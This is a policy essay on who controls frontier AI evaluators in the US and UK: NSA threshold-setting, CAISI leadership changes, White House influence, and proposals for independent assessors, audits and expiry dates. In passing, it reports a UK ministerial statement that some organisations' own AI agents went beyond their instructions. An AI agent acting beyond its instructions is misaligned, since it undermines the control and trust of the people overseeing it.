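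The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. In return, it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal authority the president uses. Applying these safeguards to every legal authority is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would stop officials from avoiding review by choosing export controls.

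The congressional override is the weakest part of the proposal. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a measure that goes to the president for signature. The president who restricted the model could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses. Congress could instead make restrictions expire after, say, 60 days unless it votes to continue them, and the president could not veto the expiry. But legislators would then be voting on one company's product while its competitors lobbied them, and a dangerous model could return to the market because Congress was in recess. Letting a judge extend the expiry date would reduce that risk.

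Under these rules, the June shutdown order would have lapsed on 26 June unless a judge approved it, only four days before Lutnick withdrew it. But Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that a judge would soon examine the evidence, and it might not have had to promise officials a role in its future launches.

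## Who controls the evaluators

Before a judge or an appeal panel sees a test result, someone has set the limit, run the test and decided what to do about the score. Suppose a model completes 14 of 20 secret hacking tasks, and the government delays its release because the limit is 12. The developer has little reason to complain about the process if one agency set the limit months earlier, another ran the test, and a third ordered the delay. The same result is less trustworthy if the testers chose the limit after seeing the score, or if their director would have been fired for reporting 11.

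A good test method protects against only some of this. An agency that sets the threshold can move it to catch one company or spare another, and officials who decide the consequence can ignore the score. Whoever appoints the testers can influence every result without touching any of them. American and British officials divide the work differently:

| Role | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
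| Sets the standard | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, for cyber capabilities | No official threshold |
| Runs the test | CAISSI and the security agencies | UK AISI |
| Decides the consequence | White House officials and the Commerce Department | Mostly the developer, since ministers cannot block a release |
| Controls the testers' jobs | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | The ministry that houses the institute |

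### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, and its director then makes the "determination". This could mean deciding where the threshold lies or which models cross it. The think tank IAPS reads it as a decision about individual models. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director has both powers, and warns that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

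The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has a consulting role in the White House text, but not in the determination. CISA may not be much of a check either. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, reports that the agency has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025 and that the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million.

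The NSA breaks into foreign networks itself, which makes it an obvious choice to judge hacking ability but also gives it an interest in the outcome. In April, Mitchell cited an Axios report that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Designating a model can give the government up to 30 days with it before other partners get access, so an agency that wants to try the best hacking tools early has a reason to set the threshold low. This doesn't show that the NSA has done so, but outsiders couldn't tell because the threshold is classified.

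### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

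Fall resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) found no stated reason for the departure (*Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Fall was in office during the June decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, but Transformer found that CAISI played only a peripheral part in them. Officials briefed Fall on the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and Fall held technical meetings with the company after the shutdown. But Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic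 to restore access.

A president's advisers normally make the final decision about a national security risk. The weakness in June was that nothing required them to ask CAISI for a finding first, or to explain any departure from it.

### The move towards the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Fall replaced Burns.

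In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to the story, which ABC News carried. In a statement, it instead mentioned the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

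If Kratsios and Cairncross also supervise the testers, they can influence the threshold, the finding, the consequence and what the public learns. The order requires the NSA director to consult both of them about covered models. Their offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. If Kratsios became CAISI's official head, Congress could call him to explain a change to a report. When staff report to him informally, a request to soften a finding may leave no record, and the Commerce Department can truthfully say that it changed nothing. None of the published accounts shows that anyone has altered a result in this way.

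Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their view has some support, since CAISI had little influence in June, when it was further from the president.

### Money and influence in Washington and London

CAISSI gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The American figures differ because Transformer includes half of a $10 million, two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computing. A third of CAISSI's money this year is therefore temporary, and Congress did not appropriate it for testing AI.

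UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. According to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities don't credit CAISI with finding any. This measure is imperfect because CAISI may report its findings in classified settings. But in June a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get both Anthropic models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

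The British institute, UK AISI, has close ties to the government, and its influence does not come from independence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. A minister could probably put as much pressure on UK AISI as the White House can on CAISI. But UK AISI has a larger budget and steadier leadership, and it publishes regularly enough that outsiders would notice if it suddenly stopped.

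### Research centres as separate assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the NSA's standards. These are private organisations, often run by universities or nonprofits, that do long-term research for a government agency. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and cyber specialists.

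The evaluators' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and gain nothing from a particular result. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud software in a similar way. An outside assessor tests the product's security, and an agency decides whether to authorise it.

The proposal protects better against influence from developers than from the government. All four centres work for the Pentagon, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, would have good reason to doubt an assessor whose budget the Pentagon controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department. It promises both "alignment with government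 priorities" and objective analysis, but these aims conflict whenever an honest finding is unwelcome to the government.

Using a laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department would reduce this problem, because the Pentagon could not punish it directly. The assessor could also check the benchmark and threshold before any company submits a model, so that the check doesn't use up any of the 30 days. After that, it would need to rerun only disputed results.

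The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that assigns accredited private auditors to AI companies, so that a developer cannot pick a lenient one. If a similar body assigned the research centres, the NSA could not pick a lenient one either.

### Moving the centre and protecting its director

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of NIST, and H.R. 9363 would order a study of the idea. According to Transformer, they have considered moving it to another office within Commerce or to the Department of Energy, War or State. Their main concern is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous.

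Moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce would change little, because the same secretary would still be in charge. Moving it to the War Department would put it under the same secretary as the NSA and remove one of the few civilian checks. The Energy Department has the best case, because it has nuclear laboratories, supercomputers and experience of keeping secrets. But NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement and no power to punish anyone, which may be why companies are willing to show it their models. A move would also take a small staff months of work, and the White House could ask any department for informal reports.

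A fixed term for the director would address the events of April more directly, but it protects the director only if the president cannot end it early. The FBI director has a ten-year term, yet presidents have fired two directors since it was introduced. The Federation of American Scientists warns that Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a federal trade commissioner, have limited how independent an agency can be.

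Congress may have more room to protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government dismiss an independent prosecutor only for good cause. The Court has since read that case narrowly, as covering officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. A director who only tested models might qualify, but one who also licensed auditors probably would not. This is another reason to keep testing separate from enforcement.

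A more modest law could require the government to give Congress written reasons before removing a director. Such a law would not have kept Fall in the job, since Fall resigned, and it might not have kept Burns, who may not have formally started.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest, because the director would have overseen tests of models from two former employers. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave few people who could do the job. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, also used to work at OpenAI. Federal ethics rules already bar employees from matters in which they have a financial interest, and normally bar them for a year from matters involving a former employer. Burns could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI to a deputy.

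Rules on testers' financial interests do less about conflicts of interest higher in government. They would not cover a political grudge, or a government stake in a company such as OpenAI, which no individual tester would own. Publishing the names of everyone who approved a finding, along with any recusals, would at least show who had been involved. For classified work, the list could go to a congressional committee instead.

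### Auditors, legislators and expiry dates

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could compare the testers' drafts with the final reports and ask who requested each change. The Commerce Department and the NSA each have one, but the president can remove them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

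The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is safer from this pressure because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss them. But it has often had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies, so a statute would need to give it explicit access to the NSA's testing records. Its audits would discourage interference and uncover patterns, such as reports that always became milder after a White House review. They also take months, so they could not help a developer whose launch was a week away.

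Legislators can act sooner if they get regular information. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the executive order left unclear which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmark and with what resources. An annual report could include these details, and should also list each test, each departure from the testers' advice and each change of leadership, with a classified annex for the NSA's work.

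Britain offers an example of this kind of scrutiny. On 7 September the AI minister told Parliament that UK AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), also listed the institute among the organisations whose own AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. On 13 October the institute appeared before a committee of MPs after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had given evidence, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs could compare the companies' accounts of testing with the institute's. But the institute shared its panel with senior government officials, which may have made it harder to criticise ministers.

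Congress can also attach an expiry date to a power, as it did with section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies. In 2024 it renewed the law for only two years and added new limits. An expiry date would also suit a power to restrict models, since officials seeking renewal would have to show how they had used the power.

An expiry date suits the testing centre less well than it suits the powers to restrict models. Under the expiry dates in H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft, a company that disliked the centre's findings could lobby Congress to let it lapse. Specialists may also avoid a job that could disappear in three years. Congress could make the centre permanent and let only the powers to restrict models expire.

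### Political accountability and capture

There is a serious argument for keeping politicians in charge. A test can show that a model will probably help criminals break into hospitals, but not whether preventing this is worth withholding a tool that hospitals also use for defence. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded in November that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Voters can remove a government that takes too many risks or bans too much, but not a laboratory director with a protected term.

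Independence from politicians can also leave testers more dependent on developers, who control access to unreleased models, employ most of the people who understand them and can pay testers much more. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. The US aviation regulator relied so heavily on industry that it let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If CAISSI had no minister to support it, a company could threaten to withdraw from voluntary testing whenever it disliked a report.

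These are good reasons for elected officials to decide what happens to a model, but they don't justify letting officials edit the test results. A president could allow the release of a model that CAISI considers dangerous, or restrict one that it considers safe, as long as the centre's finding stays unchanged in the record and the president signs a written explanation for disagreeing. Central banks and statistics offices often work in a similar way, with ministers free to dispute the figures but not to write them. Protecting the centre from company influence requires different measures, such as a waiting period before testers can join a developer whose models they have tested, and enough public funding that the centre never has to rely on industry fees.
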